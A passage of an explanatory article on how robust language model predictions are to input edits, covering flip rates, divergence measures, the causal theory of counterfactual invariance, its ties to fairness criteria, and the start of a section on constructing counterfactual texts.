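# Robustness of language model predictions to input changes, and the counterfactual test of it

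## What it means for a prediction to be robust

In machine learning, a model's prediction is robust if it stays the same when the input changes in ways that should not matter. The model may be a small program that sorts reviews into positive and negative, or a large language model that can answer medical questions, write code or grade essays. People mostly judge such models by accuracy, the share of right answers on a fixed set of test questions. This does not measure what happens when a user makes a spelling mistake, rewords a question, or gives the patient a different name. Researchers who study robustness make changes like these on purpose, called perturbations, and record how the output responds.

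Published definitions of robustness agree on the main idea. Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models*, define it as the relative insensitivity of a model's answers to meaning-preserving variants of the input, such as changed capitals, extra spaces, missing punctuation, typos and paraphrases. In *LANTERN* (2026), a model that chooses from a fixed list of answers is robust if it still chooses the right one, and a model that writes freely is robust if its response keeps the key information and stays with the original task. The standard for free writing is looser and harder to score, since two good summaries of the same article may share few words. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), who tested 30 language models in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, left long-form writing out of their robustness tests because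 they could not specify in a uniform way how an edit to the input should affect the correct output. The concepts are easiest to see where the output is a single label.

### One review, three edits

Suppose a classifier labels restaurant reviews as positive or negative, and it labels "We came on Friday and the Mexican food was good" as positive. Three separate edits to this review would misspell "Friday" as "Firday", change "Mexican food" to "Indian food", and change "good" to "bad". *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) uses the second edit as its opening example.

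The typo and the change of cuisine should leave the label alone, because the writer's opinion of the meal is the same as before. The change from "good" to "bad" should reverse it. Brittleness is a change of the prediction when the right answer has not changed, so a classifier that switches to "negative" over the typo is brittle. Sensitivity is a change of the prediction when the right answer has changed, and here everyone wants it. (Usage varies. Some authors apply "sensitivity" to both and then speak of good and bad sensitivity.)

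Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, ran tests of this kind on three commercial sentiment services and two research models, mostly with tweets about airlines. In an invariance test they made an edit that should not matter and counted a failure whenever the prediction changed. In a directional test they added a phrase such as "You are lame." and counted a failure whenever the predicted sentiment became more positive by over 0.1. The failure rates were:

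| Edit to the tweet | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two neighbouring letters swapped | 5.6% | 10.2% | 10.4% | 5.2% | 3.8% |
| One place name replaced by another | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 7.6% | 6.4% |
| Negative phrase added | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 13.2% |

The services date from November 2019, so the numbers are out of date. The test design is still used, partly because it needs no human labels. The tester only has to know how the two predictions should relate.

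A classifier that returns "neutral" for every text would have a 0% failure rate in every row of the table, because its output does not change after a typo or a new place name and does not become more positive after an insult. Its output is perfectly invariant but gives no information about any review. Ribeiro and colleagues also tested systems on short sentences with plainly positive or negative adjectives and known labels. The constant classifier would fail all of those tests, whereas the five real systems failed between 0% and 15%.

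So a low rate of unwanted change means little until one also knows the rate of wanted change. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, put the two failures into symbols. Let f(x) be the model's prediction for input x, let O(x) be the true label (O stands for an oracle, in practice a panel of people), and let x′ be the edited input. The two ways to go wrong are then

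- brittleness: O(x′) = O(x), yet f(x′) ≠ f(x)
- excessive invariance: O(x′) ≠ O(x), yet f(x′) = f(x)

Tramèr and colleagues worked with images of handwritten digits, where changing 20 pixels can turn a 3 into a 5. One model they examined was mathematically guaranteed to keep its correct prediction on 87% of test images under any change below a stated size. They then made changes below that size that altered which digit people saw. The model agreed with the human labels on 60% of the images altered by an automated procedure and 12% of those altered by hand. The guarantee was valid, but it covered edits that should have changed the prediction.

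A language model's prediction can stay the same when a change to the input should alter it. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) gave mid-2025 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, 50 programming exercises in which they had reversed the task by swapping a pivotal word, such as "max" for "min". They then ran the resulting programs on the tests for the original exercises. A program that followed the new wording should fail those tests, and 54% did. The other 46% still solved the original problem. That share fell to 34% when the researchers also replaced the descriptive function name with a neutral placeholder, so the familiar name was probably steering models towards a well-known solution. The 54% may overstate how often models followed the new wording, because a broken program could also fail the original tests, and the models failed about 8% to 15% of the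 exercises before any edit. I would not treat the result as an estimate of how common the fault is now, because the study used only 50 exercises and the models have since had successors.

### Average case and worst case

Most robustness studies try several edits on each input, and there are two natural ways to combine the results. Take n inputs with k rewordings each. Let dᵢⱼ be 1 if rewording j changes the predicted answer on input i, and 0 if it does not. Then

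average-case flip rate = (1 / nk) Σᵢ Σⱼ dᵢⱼ

worst-case flip rate = (1 / n) Σᵢ maxⱼ dᵢⱼ

The average-case figure is the chance that a random rewording of a random input changes the answer. The worst-case figure is the share of inputs for which at least one of the rewordings changes the answer.

Average-case and worst-case flip rates can differ widely. Suppose each of 10 rewordings flips an answer independently with probability 2%. The average-case flip rate is 2%. The chance that an input keeps its answer under all ten is 0.98¹⁰, or 81.7%, so the worst-case flip rate is 18.3%. With 100 rewordings, the same model would have a worst-case rate of 86.7%. These worst-case figures depend on the assumption of independence. If the same 2% of inputs flipped under every rewording, the worst-case rate would also be 2%, and if no input flipped more than once, it would be 20% for ten rewordings. The average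 therefore does not determine the worst case, and a worst-case figure is hard to interpret without knowing which edits were tried and how many.

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, give the corresponding formulas for training a model. They use a loss ℓ, a number that is larger the worse the prediction is, and a set Δ of allowed perturbations δ:

average-case risk = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ E_δ ℓ( f(x + δ), y )

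worst-case risk = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ sup_δ∈Δ ℓ( f(x + δ), y )

Here E is an average and sup is the largest value (strictly, the least upper bound) over the set. Apart from the loss, risk differs from the flip rates above because it compares the prediction with the correct answer y, while a flip rate compares it with the model's own prediction before the edit. An edit that turns a wrong answer into a right one raises the flip rate but lowers the risk, so it is worth checking which of the two a study reports.

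Robey and colleagues also define an intermediate notion, which counts an input as a failure only if more than a small proportion ρ of the perturbations around it are harmful. They propose it because a few rare perturbations can dominate the worst case and make training against it needlessly conservative. In the example with ten independent rewordings, tolerating one harmful rewording in ten lowers the share of failing inputs from 18.3% to 1.6%.

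Whether the average or the worst case matters more depends on who picks the wording. If ordinary users type questions without knowing how the model will react, the average is close to what they will experience. If an applicant can reword and resubmit a form until a screening model accepts it, the worst case is the relevant one. Liang and colleagues measured the worst case over a fixed set of mild edits, such as misspellings and changed capitals. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, the accuracy of the 530-billion-parameter model TNLG v2 fell from 72.6% to 38.9%. Finding the worst of all possible edits takes many queries, each chosen in light of the previous answers, and they judged this infeasible at their scale. The inputs found by such a search are called adversarial examples.

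### Flips and shifts in probability

The flip rate, the share of inputs whose predicted answer changes after a perturbation, is easy to compute and explain, but it is coarse. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) describe a model that assigns "yes" a probability of 95% before an edit and 85% after it. The probability of "no" has tripled, but the flip rate doesn't count this change because "yes" is still the more likely answer.

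To register such shifts one compares the whole distributions. Call them P before the edit and Q after it, and let M = ½(P + Q) be the distribution halfway between them. The Kullback-Leibler divergence of P from M is

KL(P‖M) = Σₖ P(k) log₂( P(k) / M(k) )

where k runs over the possible answers. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the average of two such terms:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

With logarithms to base 2, the Jensen-Shannon divergence runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions that share no answer. In the example, M puts 90% on "yes" and 10% on "no". The two terms are 0.0241 and 0.0177, and their average, the divergence, is about 0.021. Comparing P and Q through M gives the same result whichever version counts as the original, whereas comparing them directly gives 0.073 in one direction and 0.101 in the other.

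By contrast, if a model moves from 52% "yes" to 48%, its answer flips even though the divergence is only about 0.001. A flip rate would count this small change as a full flip, but would not count a change nearly twenty times larger that leaves the answer the same.

Real classifiers can also change their scores without changing their labels. In *How to make a racist AI without really trying*, a July 2017 ConceptNet tutorial, Robyn Speer built a sentiment classifier from standard parts. It learns a score for each word from lists of positive and negative words, averages the scores over a sentence, and labels the sentence positive if the average is above zero. It was right on 95% of the sentiment words not used in training. "Let's go get Italian food" scored 2.04, the same sentence with "Chinese" scored 1.41, and with "Mexican" 0.39. All three are labeled positive, so the flip rate among them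 is zero. Read as log-odds, though, the Italian and Mexican scores correspond to roughly 89% and 60% "positive", a divergence of about 0.08. Changing a name did change the label, from positive for "My name is Emily" (2.23) to negative for "My name is Shaniqua" (−0.47).

Computing the divergence requires the model's probabilities, which some companies do not release. Yang and colleagues note that next-word probabilities are not very informative when the answer is a long text.

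So far, the model's answer has meant its most probable option, but many systems sample the answer from the distribution instead. If a model answers "yes" with 95% probability, two runs on the same input will give different answers 9.5% of the time. If an edit lowers that probability to 85%, the original and edited inputs will give different answers 18.5% of the time, and about half of that disagreement comes from sampling alone. Yang and colleagues measured this noise by running unchanged prompts repeatedly.

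### The text there would have been

If the review classifier changes its label when "Indian" replaces "Mexican", one might conclude that the cuisine caused the change. That is a claim about what would have happened had the cuisine been different. For a text X and a factor Z, here the cuisine, Veitch and colleagues write X(z) for the text there would have been had Z been z, "leaving all else fixed". If the real review is X(Mexican), then X(Indian) is the review that the same diner would have written about an equally good meal on the same Friday, had the restaurant served Indian food. The two texts form a counterfactual pair, and Veitch and colleagues call a predictor counterfactually invariant to Z if it gives the same output on every such pair.

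A counterfactual text may differ from the original in more than one word. If a review of a Mexican restaurant praises the tacos, the version about an Indian restaurant would have to praise some other dish. Nobody ever observes both texts, because the diner ate one dinner and wrote one review, so someone has to construct the other.

Comparing average predictions on real reviews of Mexican and Indian restaurants is much easier, but it doesn't measure whether changing the cuisine in a review would change the prediction. Suppose 80 of 100 reviews of a town's Indian restaurants are favourable and 60 of 100 reviews of its Mexican restaurants are, because the Indian restaurants are better. A faultless classifier would produce a gap of 20 percentage points between the groups, even though swapping the cuisine in a review would not change any prediction. Now suppose 80 of the Mexican reviews and 60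 of the Indian reviews are favourable, but the classifier wrongly marks 20 of the favourable Mexican reviews as negative because of the word "Mexican". It would rate both groups 60% positive, although replacing "Mexican" with "Indian" would change its predictions for a fifth of the Mexican reviews.

Speer's tutorial contains both kinds of comparison. In an earlier experiment with restaurant reviews, Speer noticed that Mexican restaurants got lower sentiment scores. That difference could have come from worse restaurants or harsher customers. The sentences about going out for food rule out those explanations, because they differ in one word and express no opinion of any meal.

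Group comparisons are still useful because swapping a word cannot reproduce every difference in how two groups write. Liang and colleagues report both group comparisons and word-swap tests. When predicting tweets, the model OPT (175B) scored 1.506 bits per byte on White English and 2.114 on African American English (lower is better). The two sets contain different tweets by different people, so the gap may reflect topic and other differences as well as dialect. Still, it describes how the model performs on text those groups actually write, which a test on edited sentences may not.

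### Deciding what should not matter

Whether a change to the text is irrelevant depends on the task. Veitch and colleagues describe a second task with product reviews, predicting how many readers will mark a review as helpful. In this task, they say that changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" should not affect the prediction. For a sentiment classifier, the same edit reverses the right answer. Even the typo is harmless only for some tasks, since a program that grades spelling should respond to it. Veitch and colleagues therefore call the decision about which associations are spurious a "problem-specific judgement".

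People who disagree about whether a prediction is robust often disagree about what the task is. Language Log's *Annals of AI bias* (2023) examined a sentiment model downloaded 3.7 million times in the previous month and found that its scores differed strongly between foods. In the comments, Mark Liberman reported scores of −0.984 for barbecue and −0.987 for Polish food, while another reader got 0.863 for Indian food. The type of food is what matters if "sentiment" means the popularity of the thing mentioned, but it is irrelevant if "sentiment" means the writer's attitude, since someone who proposes going out for barbecue is presumably in favour of it. Language Log considers the writer's attitude the proper meaning and doubts that the scores estimate either one well.

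Besides swapping words, Ismailov and Asanova deleted them in steps, removing a tenth of the remaining words each time. Models still passed the original tests about 85% of the time when the function name was left in place. The researchers treat the deletions as mostly harmless noise, but they also treat the result as a sign of too much robustness. I can see a case for either view. Completing a familiar exercise from a fragment is useful if the user wanted that exercise, but it is an unjustified guess if the missing words would have asked for something else.

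Mistakes about whether a prediction should change with an attribute can do the most harm in medicine. A patient's sex is irrelevant to how a doctor should close a simple cut on the hand, but it determines whether prostate cancer is a possible diagnosis. Following an earlier study, Yang and colleagues removed questions about conditions such as ovarian and prostate cancer before swapping patients' sex. They note that their method measures whether a model responds to an attribute, not whether it should. Removing these questions handles the clear cases, but many diseases occur in both sexes and are more common in one. For those diseases, swapping the patient's sex should change the probability of the diagnosis by a definite amount, so a model that showed no change would be wrong.

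## The causal theory of invariance

Since nobody observes both texts of a counterfactual pair, Veitch and colleagues asked what ordinary data can still reveal about invariance, and how to train a model for it. In symbols, a predictor f is counterfactually invariant to a factor Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′ of Z

The definition allows exceptions only with probability zero, so a model that changes its answer on 1% of pairs fails it, though the model may be close enough for practical purposes.

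The definition does not mention the true label Y. To work out how an invariant predictor would behave on a table of reviews and labels, one needs to know how they were produced.

### Three parts of a text

Veitch and colleagues divide the text into three parts according to their causal links with Z and Y. The table gives possible examples for two tasks. One is to predict whether readers will vote a product review helpful, with the reviewer's sentiment as Z. The other is to predict a film review's star rating, with the film's genre as Z.

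| Part of the text | Causal links | Helpful votes | Star rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z-free part | Z does not affect it | Details of size and fit | Praise or complaints |
| Y-free part | No causal link with Y | Cheerful words that readers ignore | Words typical of the genre |
| Shared part | Links with both Z and Y | Extra detail from an enthusiastic reviewer | An actor who makes good comedies and bad dramas |

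Real texts are not divided like this, and Veitch and colleagues do not try to assign words to parts. They call listing all the relevant topics and tones a "herculean task". Their theory only requires the parts to exist. They prove that if Z takes discrete values, there is a Z-free part such that a predictor is counterfactually invariant exactly when its output depends only on that part.

### Text as cause and text as effect

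Readers vote on a review after reading it, so in the helpfulness task the text causes the label. Veitch and colleagues call this the causal direction. A film reviewer forms an opinion and then writes, so in the rating task the label (or the opinion it records) causes the text, which they call the anti-causal direction. The arrows in the two graphs are:

- causal direction: Z → Y-free part; Z → shared part → Y; Z-free part → Y
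- anti-causal direction: Z → Y-free part; Z → shared part ← Y; Y → Z-free part

In both graphs, Z and Y may also have a link that does not run through the text. One possible cause is confounding, where something else influences both. For example, people who review books may be more cheerful than people who review clothes, and book buyers may also be more likely to click "helpful". Sentiment and helpfulness would then be correlated even if readers did not care about sentiment.

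Selection can also produce such a link. Suppose a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and most romantic comedies reach that number but only excellent horror films do. Horror will then be associated with high ratings in the dataset, regardless of how good horror films are in general.

A model trained on such data learns to use the Y-free part of the text. Words typical of horror indicate a film's genre, which predicts its rating, even though the words do not make the film good. Veitch and colleagues call the association between Z and Y purely spurious if Z and the Z-free part together contain all the information the text gives about Y, so that the shared part adds none.

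### Signatures in ordinary data

An invariant predictor uses only the Z-free part, so if that part is statistically independent of Z, the prediction is too. To find out when this happens, one traces the paths in the graph that connect Z with the Z-free part. Two rules are enough:

- A path through a chain (A → B → C) or a common cause (A ← B → C) carries association unless one holds B fixed.
- A path through a common effect (A → B ← C) carries none unless one holds B, or something that B causes, fixed.

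In the causal direction without selection, one path between Z and the Z-free part is Z → shared part → Y ← Z-free part. A confounder U, if present, adds the path Z ← U → Y ← Z-free part. Y is a common effect on both paths, so neither path creates an association between Z and the Z-free part. An invariant model's predictions must therefore be independent of Z, which Veitch and colleagues write as f(X) ⊥ Z. In the helpfulness task, the model must predict "helpful" equally often for positive and negative reviews.

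Selection changes this when S, the condition for entering the dataset, depends on both Y and Z. Every example in the dataset meets S, so S is fixed, which opens the path Z → S ← Y ← Z-free part. Holding Y fixed closes that path, because Y is the middle of a chain, but it also opens the paths on which Y is a common effect. Independence given the label, f(X) ⊥ Z | Y, therefore holds in this case only if there is no confounding and the association is purely spurious.

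The anti-causal direction is simpler. The Z-free part is an effect of Y, and every open path to it from Z runs through Y, whether the extra link comes from confounding or selection. Holding Y fixed closes them all. The full result, Theorem 3.2 of the paper, is that a counterfactually invariant predictor satisfies:

| Direction | Further conditions | Signature |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal | None | f(X) ⊥ Z given Y |
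| Causal | No selection | f(X) ⊥ Z |
| Causal | No confounding, purely spurious association | f(X) ⊥ Z given Y |

Anyone with a dataset that records Z, or a stand-in for it, can check these signatures without writing a single counterfactual text.

### A correct model that fails the wrong check

Choosing the wrong signature can do real damage. Take an anti-causal task in which Y and Z are each 0 or 1 half the time, and agree in 30% of cases. Suppose an invariant model is right 90% of the time, whatever the values of Z and Y. Then

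P(f = 1 | Z = 1) = 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 34%

P(f = 1 | Z = 0) = 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66%

Among cases with the same label, the model's predictions have the same distribution for both values of Z, so it has the right signature. Its overall prediction rates still differ by 32 percentage points between the two groups because the proportions of each label differ. Requiring f(X) ⊥ Z would therefore penalise the model for correct predictions.

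The model can remove the 32-point gap in two ways. It can give the same answer for every text, which lowers its accuracy to 50%. Or it can use Z to even out the rates, by changing some predictions from 0 to 1 where Z = 1 and some from 1 to 0 where Z = 0. Its accuracy is then at most 75.5%, and its predictions depend on Z, which the requirement was meant to prevent.

### Training with a penalty

To train for invariance, Veitch and colleagues add a penalty to the usual loss:

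total loss = cross-entropy + λ × penalty

Cross-entropy measures how badly the predicted probabilities fit the labels, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two probability distributions. One way to compute it uses a function k that scores how similar two model outputs are. If a and a′ are outputs for random cases with Z = 0, and b and b′ are outputs for random cases with Z = 1, then

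MMD² = E k(a, a′) + E k(b, b′) − 2 E k(a, b)

If both groups have the same distribution of outputs, a pair with one output from each group is on average as similar as a pair from the same group, and the sum is zero. With the Gaussian similarity function that Veitch and colleagues used, the sum is zero only when the distributions are the same.

The marginal penalty compares all cases with Z = 0 to all cases with Z = 1. The conditional penalty makes the comparison separately for each label and adds up the results. Veitch and colleagues recommend the marginal penalty for causal-direction data with confounding, and the conditional penalty for anti-causal data or selection. Choosing between them requires knowing whether the text came before the label, which the data alone do not show.

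### When the correlation changes

An invariant model can be less accurate than other models on data like the training data. Suppose Y and Z still agree in 30% of cases, but the Z-free part of the text gives the right label only 60% of the time. A model that ignores the text and always predicts the opposite of Z is right 70% of the time, so ordinary training will favour it over the invariant model. If Y and Z agree in 80% of cases after deployment, the first model's accuracy falls to 20%, while the invariant model's stays at 60%.

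Theorem 4.2 generalises this to new data that follow the same causal graph and have the same overall share of each label, but differ in the confounder or the selection rule. Under the theorem's conditions, the invariant predictor with the lowest expected loss on the training distribution also has the lowest expected loss among invariant predictors on the new distribution. In the anti-causal direction this needs no further assumption, because the best invariant prediction depends only on how common each label is and how labels give rise to the Z-free part, and neither changes.

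In the causal direction, the association must be purely spurious, and confounding and selection cannot both be present. If there is confounding, the effects of the Z-free part and the confounder on the label must add up without interacting. Otherwise, the same words could relate to the label differently in the new data, and no amount of training on the old data would reveal the difference.

The requirement that label shares stay fixed is easy to overlook. If half the reviews in training are positive and 90% are positive in use, the theorem does not apply. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a software library for data whose mix of sources changes, relies on the same requirement. With Z as the source of a text, independence given the label implies

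P(f(X) = ŷ) = Σᵧ P(f(X) = ŷ | Y = y) P(Y = y)

The relation between source and label does not appear on the right-hand side of the equation, so changing it does not change the distribution of the predictions as long as P(Y) stays the same.

Theorem 4.2 compares invariant predictors only with each other. Other predictors can do better, because an invariant predictor discards the shared part of the text even when that part is useful everywhere. Veitch and colleagues give the example of a text that contains a certain signal exactly when Y and Z are both 1. Z affects the signal, so an invariant predictor must ignore the signal and make a constant guess. But Y is always 1 when the signal appears, so if Y and Z are independent coin flips, using the signal raises accuracy from 50% to 75%.

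Theorem 4.4 shows that, under three conditions, no predictor performs better than the invariant one in the worst case across the data distributions that Theorem 4.2 allows. The conditions of Theorem 4.2 must hold, the association must be purely spurious, and every value of Z that occurs with one label must also occur with another. Any predictor that does better in one dataset by using Z will then do worse in a dataset where the correlation is reversed. This is a good reason to want invariance if the correlation might reverse, but a weaker one if the correlation is known to be stable.

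### The experiments

Veitch and colleagues tested the theory on BERT, a pretrained text model that predates today's chatbots. In the first experiment, they attached one of two meaningless suffixes to common words such as "the" in Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery. Z was the suffix, and the label Y was whether the review had four or five stars. They picked reviews so that Z and Y agreed 30% of the time. Because they added the suffixes themselves, they could make exact counterfactual pairs by swapping them.

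The task is anti-causal, so the conditional penalty is the matching one. It brought the share of predictions that flipped down to 1.4%, with little effect on accuracy. The best result with the marginal penalty was 2.8%, and strong marginal penalties did impair accuracy, as one would expect from the arithmetic above. (Veitch and colleagues plot the flip rate without a penalty but do not state it as a number.)

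They also used the reviews without suffixes, taking the star rating as a stand-in for sentiment. The model predicted helpfulness in the causal direction and whether the product had the category tag "Clothing" in the anti-causal direction. They built test pairs by replacing adjectives from a list of positive words with random ones from a negative list, and vice versa. The matching penalty made the predicted probabilities less sensitive to the swap in both tasks, but the marginal penalty made them more sensitive on the "Clothing" task.

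The experiments also supported the domain-shift prediction. The researchers trained all models on data in which Z and Y agreed 30% of the time, then varied that rate in the test data. At 80%, the unpenalised helpfulness model did worse than chance. Models with a low value of the matching penalty kept more of their accuracy as the rate changed, but were somewhat less accurate on data like the training set.

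The last test used MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the second sentence may follow from the first, contradict it, or do neither. The task is anti-causal because annotators wrote the second sentence to fit a given label. When asked for a contradiction, they often used words like "not". The conditional penalty greatly improved accuracy on the combination of label and negation where accuracy was lowest, and reduced overall accuracy only slightly. The marginal penalty did not improve accuracy on that combination. When the penalty was too heavy, the model gave the same answer for every pair.

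These results support the advice to match the penalty to the causal direction, but in most of the tests the researchers had set the strength of the spurious correlation and knew which graph applied. Results are less clear where nobody knows the right structure. In *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement*, Jalaldoust (2026) cites standard benchmarks from 2021 on which methods for handling new data did not consistently beat ordinary training, and attributes this partly to a mismatch between the assumed structure and the real one. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that it is not obvious how to extend their two graphs to tasks such as question answering, which make up much of what people now use language models for.

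### Why the signature is not proof

A predictor can have the signature without being invariant, although every invariant predictor has it. Suppose a classifier marks half of the positive reviews and half of the negative reviews as helpful, so that its verdicts are independent of sentiment. Two different situations could produce these same data. In the first, each reviewer would have got the same verdict in either mood. In the second, half the reviewers write well only when pleased and the other half only when annoyed, so every verdict would have been different if the reviewer had been in the other mood.

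Veitch and colleagues acknowledged that the signature describes groups, while invariance concerns individual texts. They also noted that the connection between the signature and invariance can break if the graph omits a common cause of Z and X. They still considered the signature the closest proxy available from observational data, and hoped that enforcing it would make models nearly invariant.

In *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, Fawkes and Evans (2023) study how large the gap can be. They prove that no set of independence conditions bounds the probability that a prediction would stay the same, even when there are only two possible predictions. A bound can instead come from how rarely the classifier gives a verdict. For example, if it marks only 10% of each group as helpful, at most 20% of its verdicts can flip. Exact invariance is also vanishingly rare among causal models that satisfy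 the independence conditions (it has "measure zero", like a single point on a line).

Fawkes and Evans also conclude that, for almost all causal models with discrete variables, the only invariant functions are those that ignore everything downstream of Z. This conclusion is more troubling for text. If Z affects every input, only constant predictors are invariant. The Z-free part still exists in that case but contains no information.

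Useful invariant predictors can still exist for some datasets despite this result. In the suffix experiment, Z affects every text that contains one of the marked words, yet a model that ignores the suffixes is invariant and can still judge the review. The result applies to "almost all" models in a mathematical sense, and a clean edit to a few words is one of the exceptions. A change in a reviewer's mood is less likely to be an exception, because it might alter any word in the text.

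Fawkes and Evans also derive the signatures for any causal graph, by finding variables that block every non-causal route from Z to the prediction and do not lie downstream of Z on a causal route. This method reproduces the signatures of Theorem 3.2 without a technical assumption that Veitch and colleagues needed. Fawkes and Evans's negative results are consistent with the BERT experiments, in which flips became rarer, but they mean that a low penalty is no substitute for testing the model on edited texts.

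### Conditions that are sufficient

Quinzan, Casolo and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Counterfactually Invariant Predictors*, looked for a condition that guarantees invariance. They use a weaker definition of invariance, which compares distributions. Among cases that share certain observed features W, the predictions must have the same distribution for every value of Z. If W is empty, the classifier that reverses every verdict meets this definition, since half its verdicts are "helpful" whichever value Z takes. Fawkes and Evans show that such a distributional definition is equivalent to the strict one if W includes the predictor's inputs.

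Let S be a set of variables that blocks the non-causal paths. The condition is that the prediction is independent of Z and W together, given S. It guarantees invariance if the causal graph is known and if different values of the unobserved noise always lead to different values of the observed variables. An equation such as X = Z + noise satisfies the second requirement, because anyone who knows X and Z can work out the noise and hence what X would have been for another Z. This assumption about the noise lets Quinzan and colleagues get around the result that independence alone does not guarantee invariance.

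Their guarantee can be very restrictive. In their main example, W contains all the observed inputs. A predictor that computes its output from those inputs, and is independent of them given S, can only be a function of S. Exact invariance then means discarding everything that Z affects, which requires no special training. In practice they settle for partial invariance, using a penalty that also works for continuous factors and for several factors at once. They suggest first setting a tolerable loss, such as a 5% drop in accuracy, and then using the largest penalty weight that stays within it. On the two graphs of Veitch and colleagues, their method performed about as well as the original.

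Lemberger and Saillenfest (2024), in *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations*, instead construct the Z-free part directly. They start from the list of numbers that a model such as BERT uses to represent a text, and project out every direction that correlates with Z, so that no linear predictor can recover Z from what remains. To make a counterfactual, they keep the remainder and replace the removed component with the one that a regression predicts for texts with the other value of Z.

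What remains after the projection is uncorrelated with Z, but it isn't necessarily causally unaffected by Z. In the example with 34% and 66%, the Z-free evidence about the label correlates with Z because the label does. The projection would mistakenly remove that evidence too, as the marginal penalty does. Lemberger and Saillenfest leave the true label out of their causal graph because they want to explain a classifier's predictions, so their method is safer for that purpose than for training on data where Z and Y are associated.

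### Counterfactual fairness

The same condition appeared earlier in research on discrimination. According to Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, a prediction Ŷ is fair to a person with protected attribute Z = z and other features X = x if, for every other value z′,

P(Ŷ(z) = y | X = x, Z = z) = P(Ŷ(z′) = y | X = x, Z = z)

To compute the right-hand side, one infers the person's unobserved background factors from what is known about them, sets the attribute to z′, and works out the features and prediction that would result. Fawkes and Evans show that this definition is equivalent to counterfactual invariance.

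Deleting the attribute from the inputs is not enough to make a model fair. Kusner and colleagues imagine a world where aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars but are no more aggressive than anyone else, so an insurer that prices by colour alone will overcharge them. To price fairly, the insurer needs to include both colour and race in a linear model. The regression then subtracts the part of the colour preference that comes from race, and what remains reflects aggressiveness.

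Two common group measures of fairness correspond to the signatures. Demographic parity requires equal rates of each prediction across groups, which is f(X) ⊥ Z. Equalized odds requires those rates to be equal across groups among people with the same true label, which is f(X) ⊥ Z given Y. The model that was right 90% of the time satisfies equalized odds exactly but violates demographic parity, with a gap of 32 points between groups. Veitch and colleagues conclude that counterfactual fairness implies one measure or the other depending on the causal structure. They leave open whether choosing between the measures this way is ethically sound.

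*Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) goes further and claims that counterfactual fairness is equivalent to a group fairness criterion in certain settings. It is equivalent to demographic parity if the attribute distorts how labels are recorded, as when police pursue one group's crimes more often, and to equalized odds if a person's label and attribute affect whether they enter the dataset. Anthis and Veitch tested the second case on income data with a simulated attribute. The counterfactually fair model was less accurate than an ordinary one on the biased data (86.1% against 87.7%) but more accurate on unbiased data (86.6% against 85.7%).

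These equivalences assume faithfulness, meaning that no two causal effects happen to cancel out exactly. This assumption is often reasonable for natural processes, but much less so for a model trained with a fairness penalty, because the training rewards such cancellations.

The dispute is sharper over a broader claim. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argued that any algorithm with demographic parity needs only a trivial change to be counterfactually fair. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, replied with a counterexample. (Silva is one of the four authors of the original definition.) Suppose a model ranks people by how far they stand above or below the average of their own group:

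Ŷ = (X − μ_Z) / σ_Z

where μ_Z and σ_Z are the mean and standard deviation in the person's group. If X follows a bell curve in each group, the scores have the same distribution in both, so demographic parity holds. Now take someone one standard deviation above the mean, and let ρ be the correlation between the X a person has in one group and the X they would have had in the other. Their expected counterfactual score is ρ. If ρ is 0.5, the score would on average fall by half, and only if ρ is 1 does everyone keep their score. No data can reveal ρ, because nobody belongs to both groups, and even an experiment that assigned people to groups at random would not help.

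Silva's objection seems right to the extent that the equivalence depends on assumptions about ρ that no one can check. Kusner and colleagues had themselves warned that counterfactual assumptions generally cannot be falsified.

It is also unclear which effects of an attribute should count. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that, without confounding, counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity for the university's graduate admissions. But men and women applied to different departments, some much harder to enter than others, so overall admission rates could differ even if each department treated its applicants alike. Some variants of counterfactual fairness exempt chosen causal paths, such as the one through choice of department, but someone has to decide which paths are acceptable.

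Even specifying the counterfactual is hard when the attribute is a person's race. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) note in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* that one must first choose which counterfactual worlds to consider. Anthis and Veitch describe Bob, a Black defendant whom a court rates as high-risk based on where he has lived, his jobs and his record. They ask whether the White Bob was born to White parents or has parents who were born to White parents, and whether he would have grown up in the same neighbourhood. Each answer gives a different case file, so someone must pick one before the formula f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) can be applied.

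## How counterfactual texts are made, and how they go wrong

After choosing a counterfactual world, testers create the text that would exist in it by swapping words from a list, filling in templates, asking people to edit the original, or having a language model rewrite it. Some instead leave the text unchanged and alter the numbers that represent it inside the model. Each method tends to introduce its own kinds of mistakes, and a mistake in the edited text can change a prediction just as the factor under study can.

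### One sentence, four methods

Suppose a restaurant review contains the sentence "Maria said her husband loved the food, but teh service was slow", including the typing error. The factor is the customer's sex, and the tester wants the sentence as it would have been written if the customer were a man.

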